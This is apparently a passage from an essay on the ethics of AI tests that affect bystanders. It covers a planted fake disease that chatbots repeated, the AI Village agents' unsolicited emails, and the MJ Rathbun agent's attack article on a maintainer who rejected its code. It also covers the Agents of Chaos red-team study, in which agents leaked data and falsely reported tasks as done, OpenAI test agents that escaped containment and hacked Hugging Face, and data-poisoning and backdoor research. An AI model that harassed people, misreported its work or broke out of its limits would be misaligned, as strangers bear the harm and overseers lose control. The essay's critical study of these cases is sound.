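| Consent of people named | Invented authors, but invented articles placed in real journals | Real reporters agreed to appear |
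| Time before the public learned of it | About two years | Less than a month |
| Could the tester recall it? | Only in part: the server's editors decided on withdrawal, and others could copy or cite the preprints | Mostly: the article was on Germain's own site, though others could copy it |
| Would a contained test have answered the question? | For the most part | Only in part, but there was little harm to contain |

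Both falsehoods filled a data void, but only one was likely to reach people who weren't looking for it. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data shows a flat line for searches on Germain's topic, which made the topic easy to dominate. It also means that hardly anyone was asking about it. Nobody was searching for bixonimania before 2024 either, but people do ask chatbots about red eyelids, and the fake disease's symptoms could lead them to it.

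The two years are harder to defend than the choice of disease. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she noticed "immediately" that chatbots had picked up the blogs and preprints. By the summer of 2024, the team could have asked the server to withdraw both preprints and explained why. The server's guidance, *Withdrawing your preprint*, lists data fabrication among the grounds for withdrawal, though the editors decide. Banchhor and colleagues were still collecting data that July, and a withdrawal notice on the preprints by then would have given them a much better chance of noticing that the disease was fake.

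With an early withdrawal, the team would probably have lost the citation, which is one of the experiment's most striking results. But the citation tested whether doctors read the papers they cite, which is a different question from whether chatbots repeat nonsense, and the doctors had not agreed to take part in either experiment.

Withdrawing the preprints would not have removed every copy, because both carried a license that lets anyone copy and redistribute them. A notice also works better than silent deletion, which leaves people to find any remaining copies with no correction beside them. Publicity helps in a similar way by adding new pages that a search will find, and several chatbots began to give corrected answers about bixonimania after Nature's report. A tester who cannot retract a falsehood everywhere can still publish the correction widely, ideally as soon as possible.

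Researchers can contain the test by putting a fake preprint into a private copy of a search system and checking whether the model repeats it, much as *FORGE* did with its offline research assistants. That would have shown most of what the team learned about chatbots. It would not have shown whether a commercial search service would pick up the preprint, or whether the provider had added a filter for medical claims.

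When a test needs a live page, the tester can still choose a safer falsehood. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* reports discarding a claim that an invented aircraft outperformed its competitors, because it might turn up in searches about real aircraft. It also reports dropping an item that promoted an invented medical regimen, because it could hurt someone who found it outside the study. Bixonimania was milder, since the May preprint suggests little beyond sunglasses, sunscreen and blue-light filters. But a disease in an invented species of fish would also have tested whether chatbots repeat joke papers, and no patient would have received a false diagnosis. It would have been a weaker test of how chatbots respond to a person's symptoms, and the team would have had to decide whether that part needed the open web.

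### Did anybody come to harm?

Nobody has identified a patient harmed by bixonimania, or published a count of the people who received an answer mentioning it before the hoax became public. The chatbots' providers might be able to get that number from their records, but the team could not, so it could not know how many people its experiment was reaching.

A popular thread in May 2026 claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with the disease. *Bixonimania*, an essay in the newsletter AI Central, traces the figure to OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day, which is unrelated to this disease. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, also lists the case in its database of AI incidents. The entry, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, calls the outcome "a clear harm". An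 AI wrote that assessment, it names nobody who was harmed, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the database as its official view. The entry is fair in saying that people might have worried needlessly or taken the wrong action.

The most likely harm was probably small. N1's *How a scientist of Bosnian origin tricked artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that chatbots referred users to ophthalmologists, and someone with persistently sore eyes may benefit from seeing one even if the reason given is nonsense. It would be worse if somebody accepted the invented explanation, bought tinted glasses and left an infection untreated. This was probably rare, since bixonimania came up late in Osmanovic Thunström's conversations. But she had invented the disease herself and ran only a handful of trials, and nobody followed up real users.

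The retraction is the only clear harm to identifiable people. Banchhor and colleagues bear much of the blame, because they would have seen warning signs with even a quick look at the May preprint. But they mentioned bixonimania in only one sentence of their discussion, and they based their finding about screen time on their patients. Those 250 patients gave their time to a study that the journal has retracted, and they had no part in choosing its references.

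The hot-dog article has no comparable victim. Some people may have come away with a false belief about Germain's appetite.

### The testers' defense

In remarks that N1 quotes, Osmanovic Thunström said her experiment reflected the fact that people "have forgotten to be skeptical" when information comes so easily. She says she was not simply out to mock AI, and she has warned that others may use the same technique maliciously. Germain could say something similar, since he had been tipped off that people were already using the technique he tested, and journalists often justify a limited deception by the public's interest in what it exposes. The concern about health is also plausible. According to AI Central's essay, ECRI, an independent patient-safety organization, ranked the misuse of chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026.

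People are easy to fool. *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, which the vaccine alliance Gavi republished from The Conversation, describes a Cambridge event where four people presented research and the audience voted on who was lying. The audience suspected the two honest researchers more than the two impostors. One person doubted a real astrophysicist because her field, galactic archaeology, had "too cool a name to exist."

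This supports Osmanovic Thunström's point about people, but it weakens the case for relying on jokes as a safety measure. If an odd name can make real research look fake, readers may be poor at judging what an odd name means. The larger problem is that many of the people at risk never saw the jokes. The chatbots' answers included the pink eyelids and the blue light but left out the Sideshow Bob Foundation, so a patient who asked a chatbot did not get the fair warning that a doctor who opened the preprint did.

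The team had also expected some kind of filter to keep the preprints out of the chatbots' answers, so part of the protection for bystanders depended on a filter whose existence the experiment was meant to test. That expectation may have been reasonable in March 2024, but the team knew within weeks that it was wrong. Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, a short teaching note, asks whether the team should have left the preprints online. The best argument for doing so is that a public correction would have ended the experiment, and providers might have fixed only their answers about this one word. That could justify a few more months with a fixed end date, but it is a weak reason for waiting until a journalist's report ended the experiment.

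### Studying poisoned training data without poisoning it

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already shown in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that outsiders could tamper with training data, and they did so without planting anything. One of the datasets they examined, LAION-400M, lists the web addresses of about 400 million captioned images and leaves each developer to download the pictures. Some addresses had expired, so anyone could buy them and put different pictures there. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images. They told the people who maintained the affected datasets and suggested defenses.

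They also studied datasets built from periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. An attacker who knows when the next snapshot is due can make a false edit just before it. Volunteers may remove the edit within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot. This is a small example of the recall problem. The researchers could explain it without vandalizing an article.

Their work showed that bad data could get in, but not what it would do to a model. Later researchers trained their own models to find out. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the text in a copy of a popular training set with medical misinformation. Models trained on it were more likely to make harmful medical errors, but did as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*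 (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents could plant a hidden weakness in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The weakness made a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. Teaching a model a false fact may take a different number of documents.

These experiments are much better evidence about training than bixonimania is. The researchers knew exactly what had gone into each model and could compare it with a clean one, and no patient was relying on the answers. They could not test whether the private filters of a company such as OpenAI or Google would have caught the false text. A tester who wants to know that may have to put something on the open web, but it can be a harmless made-up word instead of a disease. Common Crawl's index is public, so the tester can check whether the page has entered the archive before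 asking any chatbot about it.

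## What if the experiment sends an AI agent to deal with strangers?

A false web page affects people who happen to ask about its subject, but an AI agent can look people up and contact them. In 2025 and 2026, testers gave agents email accounts, or the means to submit code and publish articles, and let them run for days with little supervision. Many of the strangers affected probably lost about a minute. One spent hours defending his reputation, and another spent tens of hours clearing up afterwards.

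### How a goal reaches strangers

Suppose a tester wants to know how well an agent can raise money. The tester could give the agent the names of 20 volunteers who have agreed to receive appeals, and the agent would deal only with them. But if the tester gives the agent an email account and tells it to raise as much as possible, the agent has to choose whom to ask, and so it selects the human subjects for an experiment that is supposed to measure its own judgment.

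The agent's tools determine what strangers have to deal with. An agent with email can fill inboxes. One that can submit code makes work for the maintainer of a shared program, who has to read each proposed change before accepting or refusing it. One that can write to the web can leave text for somebody else to correct or delete.

A tester who gives an agent an open-ended goal and open web access doesn't know whom the test will affect or how. This makes the risk harder to estimate than in the story contest, where the most anyone could lose was a prize.

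### AI Village

Sage, an American nonprofit, started AI Village in April 2025. It gave four AI agents a computer, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could, and has since added agents and changed the goal many times. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, quotes the organizers' report from that November. Four Claude models had sent about 300 emails to NGOs and game journalists in two weeks. Most contained factual errors, inventions or possibly lies. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so many of the emails probably reached nobody.

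A month later the organizers asked ten agents to do random acts of kindness. The instructions, which appear in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), Sage's own page on the week, told them to do as many as they could, for a variety of people, and to work in different directions so that they didn't all attempt the same thing. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

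Hundreds of emails were a predictable result, because the agents had email accounts and their instructions rewarded contacting as many people as possible and encouraged them to spread out. The confirmation rule was presumably meant to ensure that the kindness was real, but it also demanded more of recipients, who had to respond for an act to count, even if they had enjoyed the note. The agents checked carefully that each email had been sent, but had no comparable check on whether anybody wanted it. AI Digest's AI-written summary of the week, which may contain mistakes, records one confirmed positive response by Christmas Day, from a woman with a chair-caning business.

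On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. It had taken his address from the technical record of a code change. Pike wrote on social media that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Guido van Rossum, who created the language Python, also received a thank-you note and replied "Stop." Dan Abramov, another well-known programmer, told the agent that spamming people was not a kindness and asked it to confirm that it had raised the subject with the others.

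Willison, a software developer, reconstructed the Pike email from the logs that AI Village publishes. He thought the experiment was an interesting test of the models until it began to waste the time of people who had nothing to do with it. He thought the organizers missed the point by worrying about errors in the earlier emails, because even an accurate email would have been unsolicited and sent without human review. He argued that a human should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time.

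Adam Binksmith, AI Village's co-creator, replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the team had not really grappled with the problem. He said the project wanted to see how well agents could do real tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organizing an event, and that the agents needed real accounts to do them. Gizmodo also quotes him as saying that it is valuable to observe how agents approach open-ended goals. He expected the time wasted to be "pretty minimal", but conceded that the team should probably have acted sooner, when the agents first wrote to organizations.

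That concession seems right, since the organizers had described the 300 emails in public a month before they set the Christmas goal. The defense about real tasks is stronger when people choose to take part, as a shop's customers and an event's guests do, but Pike didn't choose to receive an email. The organizers could also have had the agents save their messages as drafts, which would have shown whom each agent chose, how it found the address and what it got wrong. Drafts would not have shown how strangers reacted, but studying those reactions is the part of the experiment that most needed the strangers' agreement.

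On December 26 the organizers told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents then began preparing contributions to other people's software, and the organizers had to forbid those too. When organizers ban one channel at a time, agents can move to another. Willison at first thought that shutting off the email accounts would have been better than giving an instruction, but then noticed that the agents could open new accounts through a browser, so a technical restriction would have had to cover the browser as well.

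The project could still let its agents interact with people outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the AI Village agents, later used a forum account labeled as a bot to post a request for donations to Doctors Without Borders. The post did not go to anyone's inbox, and people who saw it could ignore it.

### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected the code, and the agent published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him. Shambaugh describes the aftermath in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog. He believes the agent's article was an attempt to shame him into accepting the change.

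Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply. He was unusually well prepared, because he already knew how such agents worked and had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists. Somebody who knew less might have feared for their safety, thinking an obsessive human had written the article. The technology site Ars Technica then made things worse by covering the story with quotations that an AI had fabricated and attributed to Shambaugh. The reporter was at fault, not the agent, but Shambaugh still had to get the quotations corrected.

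The agent's activity records show a continuous 59-hour session from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in, and the agent kept working for another 51 hours. About a week after the article, it was still submitting code to other projects and posting on its blog, and nobody had come forward as its owner.

Shambaugh thinks the agent's regular activity, day and night, is good evidence that it was acting autonomously. The activity does show that software was doing the posting, but it is weaker evidence about who thought of the article, since an owner could have typed a single instruction at any point in the session. The agent's own statements don't help, because it wrote both that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers and that it had deployed itself.

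The owner later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's follow-up post, the owner described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. That may well have been the motive, but it doesn't explain why the agent was still running. If the owner ordered the attack, the owner was using the agent to harass Shambaugh. If not, either nobody was watching the experiment or somebody watched the agent attack a stranger and left it on. The last two possibilities are less malicious, but the risk to Shambaugh's reputation was the same in all three.

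Testing the original question also made work for maintainers, even if nothing went wrong. An agent can't show that it is a useful contributor unless a maintainer reads its code, and each rejection takes that person's time. The owner could have asked a project for permission, or set the agent to work on a copy of a library with a volunteer playing the maintainer. The volunteer could even have rejected good code on purpose to see what the agent did next. A hostile response would have been a clear warning, though a calm one would not have proved much, since the model might have recognized the test.

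### Agents of Chaos

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), studied similar agents that same February. They used OpenClaw, the open-source software that also ran MJ Rathbun. OpenClaw connects a language model to tools, a memory and messaging channels. The researchers put each agent on its own isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer, and connected it to a private chat server. The agents had working email accounts and very few restrictions on what they could do with their machines.

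Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks, all of them volunteers from the laboratory or interested collaborators. The organizers encouraged them to try to break the agents. They found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed libelous claims to one another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not.

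As in the Rathbun affair, an agent in one case responded disproportionately. A researcher asked an agent named Ash to keep a secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so with the researcher's approval it disabled its whole local email setup and lost access to its mail. The secret was an invented password, and both the researcher and Ash's owner belonged to the project, so the test exposed the failure without leaving a stranger to deal with it.

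In an earlier mishap, the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop. They needed several days to get this right. If the agent had been writing to journalists, some of them would have received the same reply repeatedly.

The isolation protected the researchers' own computers and files, but an agent with a working email account could still write to anyone. The researchers began by giving agents the names of lab members and telling them to send greetings, and some agents failed to find the right address. Shapira and colleagues don't describe any harm to an outsider from this, but an email to a wrongly guessed address could have reached one. The greetings came before the open invitation to take part, so some lab members may have received one before agreeing to participate.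 A greeting from a colleague's agent is a very small imposition, and a list of approved addresses would have kept the agents from writing to wrong addresses.

The study cannot fully replace a live one. Its participants were experts trying to cause trouble, and most of the agents' actions began with a human request, even when the researchers had told an agent to act on its own. It therefore provides little evidence of what an agent would do during 59 hours in public. It does show that testers can find many of these failures among people who have agreed to take part.

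### Spillover from large laboratories

Large laboratories burden outsiders too. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California later sued OpenAI over the break-in. An investigation by the independent evaluator METR found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days, Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports. Hugging Face's employees worked around the clock to respond. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the company rebuilt affected machines, brought in outside specialists and recommended that users replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for software. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. In a separate episode that began in May, OpenAI's agents made more than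 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that Fortune (2026) calls largely dormant. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd and other independent researchers uncovered the edits, as Seetharaman and Satter report in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The site still had a human moderator, who spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages, a total of tens of hours according to Business Today (2026).

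OpenAI had planned to run the July test in a closed environment and did not choose to experiment on Hugging Face. But when containment fails, an outsider suffers the same harm as if it had been chosen as a subject. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability and had deliberately switched off some of the usual safeguards, so it had reason to expect that an escape would be dangerous to somebody.

A second report from Fortune (2026) describes activity by OpenAI's agents on a dozen more sites, including a high school teacher's chemistry wiki. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found edits that were never published, and thinks the agents may have contributed to disruptions of its sites. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, notes that Wikipedia lets bots edit if their operators disclose them and volunteer editors approve them. A tester who wanted to study an agent on Wikipedia therefore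 had a way to ask permission first, whereas there is usually no such process for emailing strangers.

### Comparing the cases

| | AI Village | MJ Rathbun | Agents of Chaos | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the tester foresee the effect on strangers? | Yes, the goal called for it | The work for maintainers, yes; the attack, less clearly | Mostly avoided by design | Not intended, but a known danger if containment failed |
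| Supervision | Public logs, but no review before sending | Little or none that outsiders could see | Humans started most actions | Failed to catch the activity in time |
| Labeling as AI | Clear, with a link to the project | Recognizable as an AI, with no named owner | Participants knew | Many wiki posts signed as agents; Hugging Face at first didn't know whose agents they were |
| Ability to stop | The organizers stopped the emails within about a day of the complaints | Only the unknown owner could | The owners controlled the machines | OpenAI could, once it knew |
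| Repair | A public explanation and new rules | None known in the first week | Little needed outside the project | Help for Hugging Face and notices to other services; the wiki's moderator cleaned up alone |

AI Village does worst on foreseeability because its organizers had the clearest warning, but it did the least harm of the three cases that reached strangers. The organizers deserve some of the credit for that, since they identified the project in each email, published what the agents did, and changed the rules quickly. They were also lucky, because the same setup could have produced something like the Rathbun article if an agent had reacted badly to a complaint.

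The email to Pike was labeled as coming from an AI and linked to the project. The label also warned that conversations with the agent were public by default, so he could not reply privately. Willison criticized signing the emails with the model's name, since some people blamed Anthropic, which had made Claude but had nothing to do with the experiment. A label is much more useful if it names a person who can switch the agent off. Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an AI, but he had nobody to complain to.

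Supervision has to include checking what actually happened. Shapira and colleagues' agents sometimes reported success when the task was unfinished, so a tester who reads only an agent's own account could miss a good deal. OpenAI had far more staff and money than a hobbyist, yet Seetharaman and Satter write that its agents' plot against Hugging Face went undetected for more than a week. This suggests that a tester can't rely on letting an agent run and stepping in at the first sign of trouble.

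Repairing the damage depends on telling people about it. Hugging Face published its notice on July 16 without knowing whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged on July 21 that the agents were its own. OpenAI told the owners of the other services directly and helped Hugging Face investigate. It was slower to speak about the German wiki. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI had known about that incident for weeks before the researchers' report appeared on September 4. The next day the company confirmed what its agents had done and said that such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The moderator had finished cleaning up more than a month earlier. An earlier announcement might not have saved the moderator any work, but it would have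 given the owners of other sites a reason to check their own.

### Can't people just delete it?

To test Binksmith's estimate that the emails wasted little time, suppose 300 people each receive one. Of these, 240 delete it in 15 seconds, 45 spend two minutes reading it, and 15 spend 20 minutes finding out who sent it, replying or complaining. These figures are invented, but they seem plausible.

| Response | People | Time each | Total |
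|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 240 | 15 seconds | 1 hour |
| Read | 45 | 2 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Investigate or reply | 15 | 20 minutes | 5 hours |
| All | 300 | 1.5 minutes on average | 7.5 hours |

On these numbers, Binksmith is right about the typical recipient. An average loss of a minute and a half is trivial, and people put up with worse from advertisers every day. But two-thirds of the lost time falls on the 15 people who take the email seriously, and "just delete it" doesn't help them. The calculation also counts only time, so it leaves out anger like Pike's.

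The defense gets weaker as more people run the same experiment. Writing a thank-you note by hand takes longer than reading one, which limits how many anybody gets. An agent removes that limit. AI Village's agents tended to pick famous people, including Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and other people's agents would probably pick many of the same ones. If 1,000 testers each let an agent send one email to the same programmer, that programmer would lose more than four hours even if each email took only 15 seconds to delete. Blocking one sender wouldn't stop the other 999. A standard label that email software could recognize would help by letting people filter out all such messages at once.

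A person could instead check each of the 300 emails before it goes out. At a minute per email, this would take five hours, which is less time than the recipients lose in this example. A tester who thinks a minute is too little for strangers to complain about has little reason to object to spending it, especially since the tester wanted the experiment. The check would stop some of the emails and give the tester a better record of what the agents were trying to do.

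Outside email, people may be unable to delete what an agent produces, or the work of deleting it may be most of the harm. Shambaugh could not delete an article on the agent's own website, and blocking the agent would not have stopped other people from reading it. The moderator of the German wiki was at one stage deleting about 100 pages a day, while the agents were creating about 400. A small site can block contributors like these by closing itself to public edits, but then its human contributors can't edit it either. The moderator gave up evenings to this work, and probably lost more time than all 300 recipients in the email example combined.

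## When may a tester put people at risk without their consent?

Medical researchers faced this question long before AI testers did. A volunteer in an HIV trial can infect a partner. A trial that treats one organ in a dead donor's body can affect the donor's other organs, which surgeons then transplant into patients who never joined the trial. Bioethicists have argued since at least 2005 about what researchers owe such people. The Office for Human Research Protections, a US government agency, held a workshop on the subject in 2021 and summarized the talks in *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021). The speakers disagreed on many points, including whether ethics boards should be responsible for protecting bystanders.

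### Asking everyone first

On one view, a bystander should have the same right to refuse as a participant. The first premise is that researchers may not expose participants to risk for other people's benefit unless the participants agree. The second is that a bystander who runs a similar risk matters just as much. In *Minimal or reasonable?*, Fernandez Lynch (2020) makes a preliminary case for something close to the second premise, arguing that participants and bystanders who face similar risks may deserve the same protection when neither group can consent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who spoke at the OHRP workshop, thought that bystanders arguably have at least as strong a claim as participants, since bystanders have neither agreed to the risk nor heard about it.

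Asking people for consent also alerts them to the risk. Seema Shah, a medical ethicist at the same workshop, pointed out that people can't guard against a risk they don't know about, so she worried more about unusual risks than common ones. An unwanted email from an AI agent is a common nuisance, and anyone who uses email knows how to deal with it. An invented disease is more worrying, because hardly anyone who gets a diagnosis thinks to check whether the disease exists.

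Steel objects that a general right to refuse would stop nearly all research. Even a safe drug trial can make it harder for the neighbors to park. If every neighbor had a participant's rights, any one of them could block the trial by refusing, or agree and then end it halfway through by withdrawing. Steel also thinks nobody has such a right in ordinary life. Suppose driving to work slightly raises a pedestrian's risk of death, while staying at home slightly raises the risk that the floor will collapse on the neighbor downstairs. If the pedestrian and the neighbor could each forbid whatever endangers them, the driver would not be allowed to do either.

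This is a good argument against giving everybody a veto, but it doesn't excuse a tester who could easily have asked. Germain got consent from the reporters he named in his hot-dog ranking, and AI Village could have given its agents a list of volunteers to email. Someone who plants a false web page can't ask its readers first, because they could be anyone.

Steel argues that when researchers can't ask each person, a community can give permission through its laws. On this view, researchers who follow the rules of a legitimate democratic state already have the community's consent, and consulting local people can improve a study but isn't usually needed to authorize it. The argument fits hospital research better than AI testing, because legislatures have made decisions about drug trials by regulating them, while it is much harder to find a decision about hidden instructions to AI judges in a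 law whose drafters had never heard of such instructions.

### Used, or merely in the way

A different argument, based on Kant's principle that we should not treat people merely as means to our ends, supports giving bystanders less protection than participants. A researcher who infects a volunteer needs that infection to get a result. If the volunteer then infects a neighbor, the researcher gains nothing, so the neighbor's illness is a side effect. Anyone who thinks using a person is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect will therefore tend to worry less about the neighbor.

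Nir Eyal, in *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics*, presents this reasoning as a weakness of Kantian ethics. He adds that many modern Kantians also give less weight to small risks spread over many people than to a large risk concentrated on a few known people, and usually nobody knows in advance which bystander a study will hurt. He objects that neither reason for giving a harm less weight makes it any smaller, and that the neighbor is just as ill whatever part the illness played in the researcher's plan.

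One way to tell whether a researcher is using someone is to ask whether the experiment would still work if the harm never happened. Daniel Nelson, formerly of the US Environmental Protection Agency, told the OHRP workshop about a professor who wrote to 200 top restaurants claiming that a diner had suffered severe food poisoning, to see how managers responded. The experiment needed the managers to worry, but it would have worked without anyone blaming the chef or firing a waiter. Yet a waiter who lost a job over the letter would be far worse off than a manager who spent an afternoon writing an apology. The test helps us judge how the professor treated the managers, but it is a poor guide to who suffered most.

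The same check works fairly well for AI tests. If a tester wants to know whether people follow false medical advice from a chatbot, the misled users are the evidence, and the tester is using them. If the tester only wants to know what the chatbot will say, one private conversation can show that, and others who receive the same advice are affected as a side effect. The bixonimania experiment was mostly of the second kind, because Osmanovic Thunström could read the chatbots' answers herself. The doctors who cited the fake disease are a harder case, since their mistake became one of the experiment's best-known results. AI Village clearly used the strangers its agents emailed, because an act of kindness counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

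The writer in tenth place is usually in a different position, because the test doesn't depend on that writer's loss. If the organizer of the story contest quietly added an eleventh prize, the writer would still get $1,000 and the tester would learn just as much about the AI judge. The case is less clear when the tester also wants the money. There are only ten prizes, so a tester who sets out to win one can't really call another writer's loss an accident.

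This makes the contestant's loss a little easier to justify, because the contestant can't complain that the tester used them as a means. But they can still complain of losing to a hidden instruction. The doctrine of double effect, which traditionally draws this distinction, also requires a good enough reason for the side effect, and on many versions the person acting has to avoid it where possible. The loss is hard to accept as a side effect because the tester could have emailed the organizer to arrange an entry outside the prize pool and learned just as much.

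A better reason to worry less about the contestant is that the tester can repair most of the loss. *Disparate compensation policies for research related injury*, which compares the rules in five countries, describes a principle of compensatory justice under which whoever injures someone owes that person compensation. Following this principle in the contest costs the tester almost nothing, because if the trick works, the tester has $1,000 that would otherwise have gone to the tenth-placed writer, and can tell the organizer and hand it over. A tester who keeps the prize loses the best available defense. Even with repayment, the writer misses the publicity that a winner gets and still hasn't consented to the test.

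Misled users are much harder to compensate. The tester doesn't know who they are, and many will never find out that they were misled. Donating to a patients' charity might be decent, but it would probably not help the people who were harmed.

### What counts as a reasonable risk?

If testers can't always ask for consent, there has to be some limit on the risk they may impose. Bioethicists have proposed three limits, the strictest of which is that the risk to outsiders be reduced to near zero. It came from a group of experts whom the US National Institutes of Health asked in 2017 whether to fund a trial that would deliberately infect volunteers with Zika virus to help develop a vaccine. A volunteer might pass the virus to a sexual partner, and Zika can harm a fetus. The group set the limit so low because outsiders would not know about the risk, could not protect themselves and had not agreed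 to it. Scientists were unsure at the time how long an infected person could transmit the virus, so nobody could promise to meet that limit. The group advised against the trial, and it did not take place.

Fernandez Lynch, a member of that group, later questioned the standard. US rules let researchers enroll some participants without their consent if the risk is "minimal", meaning roughly no greater than the risks of daily life. A near-zero limit for bystanders would therefore give them more protection than these participants get. She saw no reason for that difference, so minimal risk looks like the natural limit for both.

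But she also considered a more flexible limit from outside medicine. Under US negligence law, people may expose others to risk without asking as long as they behave reasonably. She explained at the OHRP workshop that reasonableness depends on the value of the activity compared with what it puts at risk, whether there was a safer way to do it, and whether the people at risk could have protected themselves. If the risks of research are no different in kind from other risks, she suggests, then a reasonable risk may be the right limit for bystanders and for participants who can't consent. She presents this as a preliminary case. Someone still has to show that the existing legal standards are morally sound and that the two limits would lead to different decisions in practice.

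The three considerations fit AI tests well. Germain's ranking put almost nothing at risk, so it hardly matters that his readers couldn't protect themselves. MJ Rathbun's owner did worse on the second consideration, because a volunteer could have played the maintainer. The bixonimania team has a decent case for putting people at risk in the first few weeks, but a much weaker one after that, when it could have asked the server to withdraw the preprints.

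Courts have worked out what "reasonable" means over many years of cases, but no similar body of decisions exists for people who send AI agents to strangers. In practice the tester decides what is reasonable, and testers tend to judge their own experiments favorably. Jonathan Herington, a philosopher at the workshop, added that people differ in how well they can protect themselves. A dermatologist could have quickly recognized that bixonimania was made up, but a worried teenager with sore eyes probably couldn't have.

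The comparison with everyday risks is also weaker than it looks. Driving endangers pedestrians, but most pedestrians also benefit from roads, many drive themselves, and drivers carry licenses and insurance. A person who receives a false diagnosis from a chatbot gets no comparable benefit or protection from the tester. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* notes that philosophers have done surprisingly little to work out when we may expose others to risks like those of driving. The comparison therefore relies on practices that we accept without quite knowing what justifies them.

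### Limits on what volunteers may accept

Protecting bystanders may also restrict what participants can agree to. Suppose an adult wants to join an important but very dangerous study. She can accept the risk to herself, but if she is badly injured, the news may put other people off vaccines or hospitals, and her consent doesn't cover their losses. Eyal notes that a utilitarian might turn her away for that reason.

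Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, point out that public trust is an odd basis for limiting research risks, because it supports a limit only if the public finds out about the harm. Researchers who injured volunteers and kept it secret would escape the objection, though most people would think the secrecy made it worse. Segal and Wendler still think some risks are too high even for consenting adults, and look for a reason that doesn't depend on outsiders' reactions.

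Protecting bystanders can make a study harder on its participants. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* notes that strictly isolating infected volunteers can bring the risk to their neighbors close to zero, but that isolation is a considerable burden on the volunteers.

In AI testing, the limit on volunteers has a firmer basis than public trust. A volunteer might give an experimental agent access to their real inbox, knowing that it may delete or forward anything. The volunteer can accept the loss of their own messages, but can't accept on a friend's behalf the risk that the agent will send the friend's medical news to a stranger. The friend would be harmed even if the public never heard about it, so Segal and Wendler's objection doesn't apply. The tester could avoid the problem by using a mailbox full of invented messages,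 though the test would be less realistic.

### Losing to somebody else

Competition for scarce goods needs separate treatment because somebody has to lose with or without an experiment. Cohen (2019), in *Organ Donor Intervention Trials and Risk to Bystanders*, distinguishes trials that affect the organ a bystander receives from trials that change who receives one. A false health page is more like the first kind of trial, and a rigged contest is more like the second.

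Robertson (2020) argues in *The Ethics of Research That May Disadvantage Others* that research of the second kind is usually permissible. In one of his examples, researchers offer a new course to some students at a school that gives only a limited number of A grades. If the course works, a student who takes it may get an A that would otherwise have gone to a student who wasn't offered it. In another example, a new drug makes very sick patients eligible for scarce ventilators, and someone else may die for lack of one.

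- Nobody knows yet whether the course works. Researchers are supposed to run trials only when experts are genuinely uncertain about the result, so an ethics board shouldn't assume that Bert will lose anything. Robertson admits that this doesn't fully answer Bert, who can object to a mere chance of losing.

- Bert suffers a setback but no harm. Robertson takes this distinction from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined a harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. We set back other people's interests whenever we apply for the same job or study for the same exam, and they have no right to stop us. Asking for Bert's consent would really mean giving him a veto over Adam's education.

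- The result without the experiment had no special claim to be fair. Bert might have been ahead because his parents paid for a tutor.

- Stopping the study would reduce what Adam learns without teaching Bert anything. Philosophers call this leveling down.

Robertson counts a setback as a harm only if it is wrongful, so the claim that Bert isn't harmed depends on the experiment not wronging him, which Bert disputes. A dying patient who loses out on a ventilator may take little comfort in the loss being a setback rather than a harm. Robertson replies that Adam has a right to compete fairly, and that blocking him would harm him to benefit someone with no better claim. Students competing for an A and patients competing for a ventilator both have that right, but it covers only permitted means. Robertson explicitly excludes methods that are illegal or that a school prohibits as cheating.

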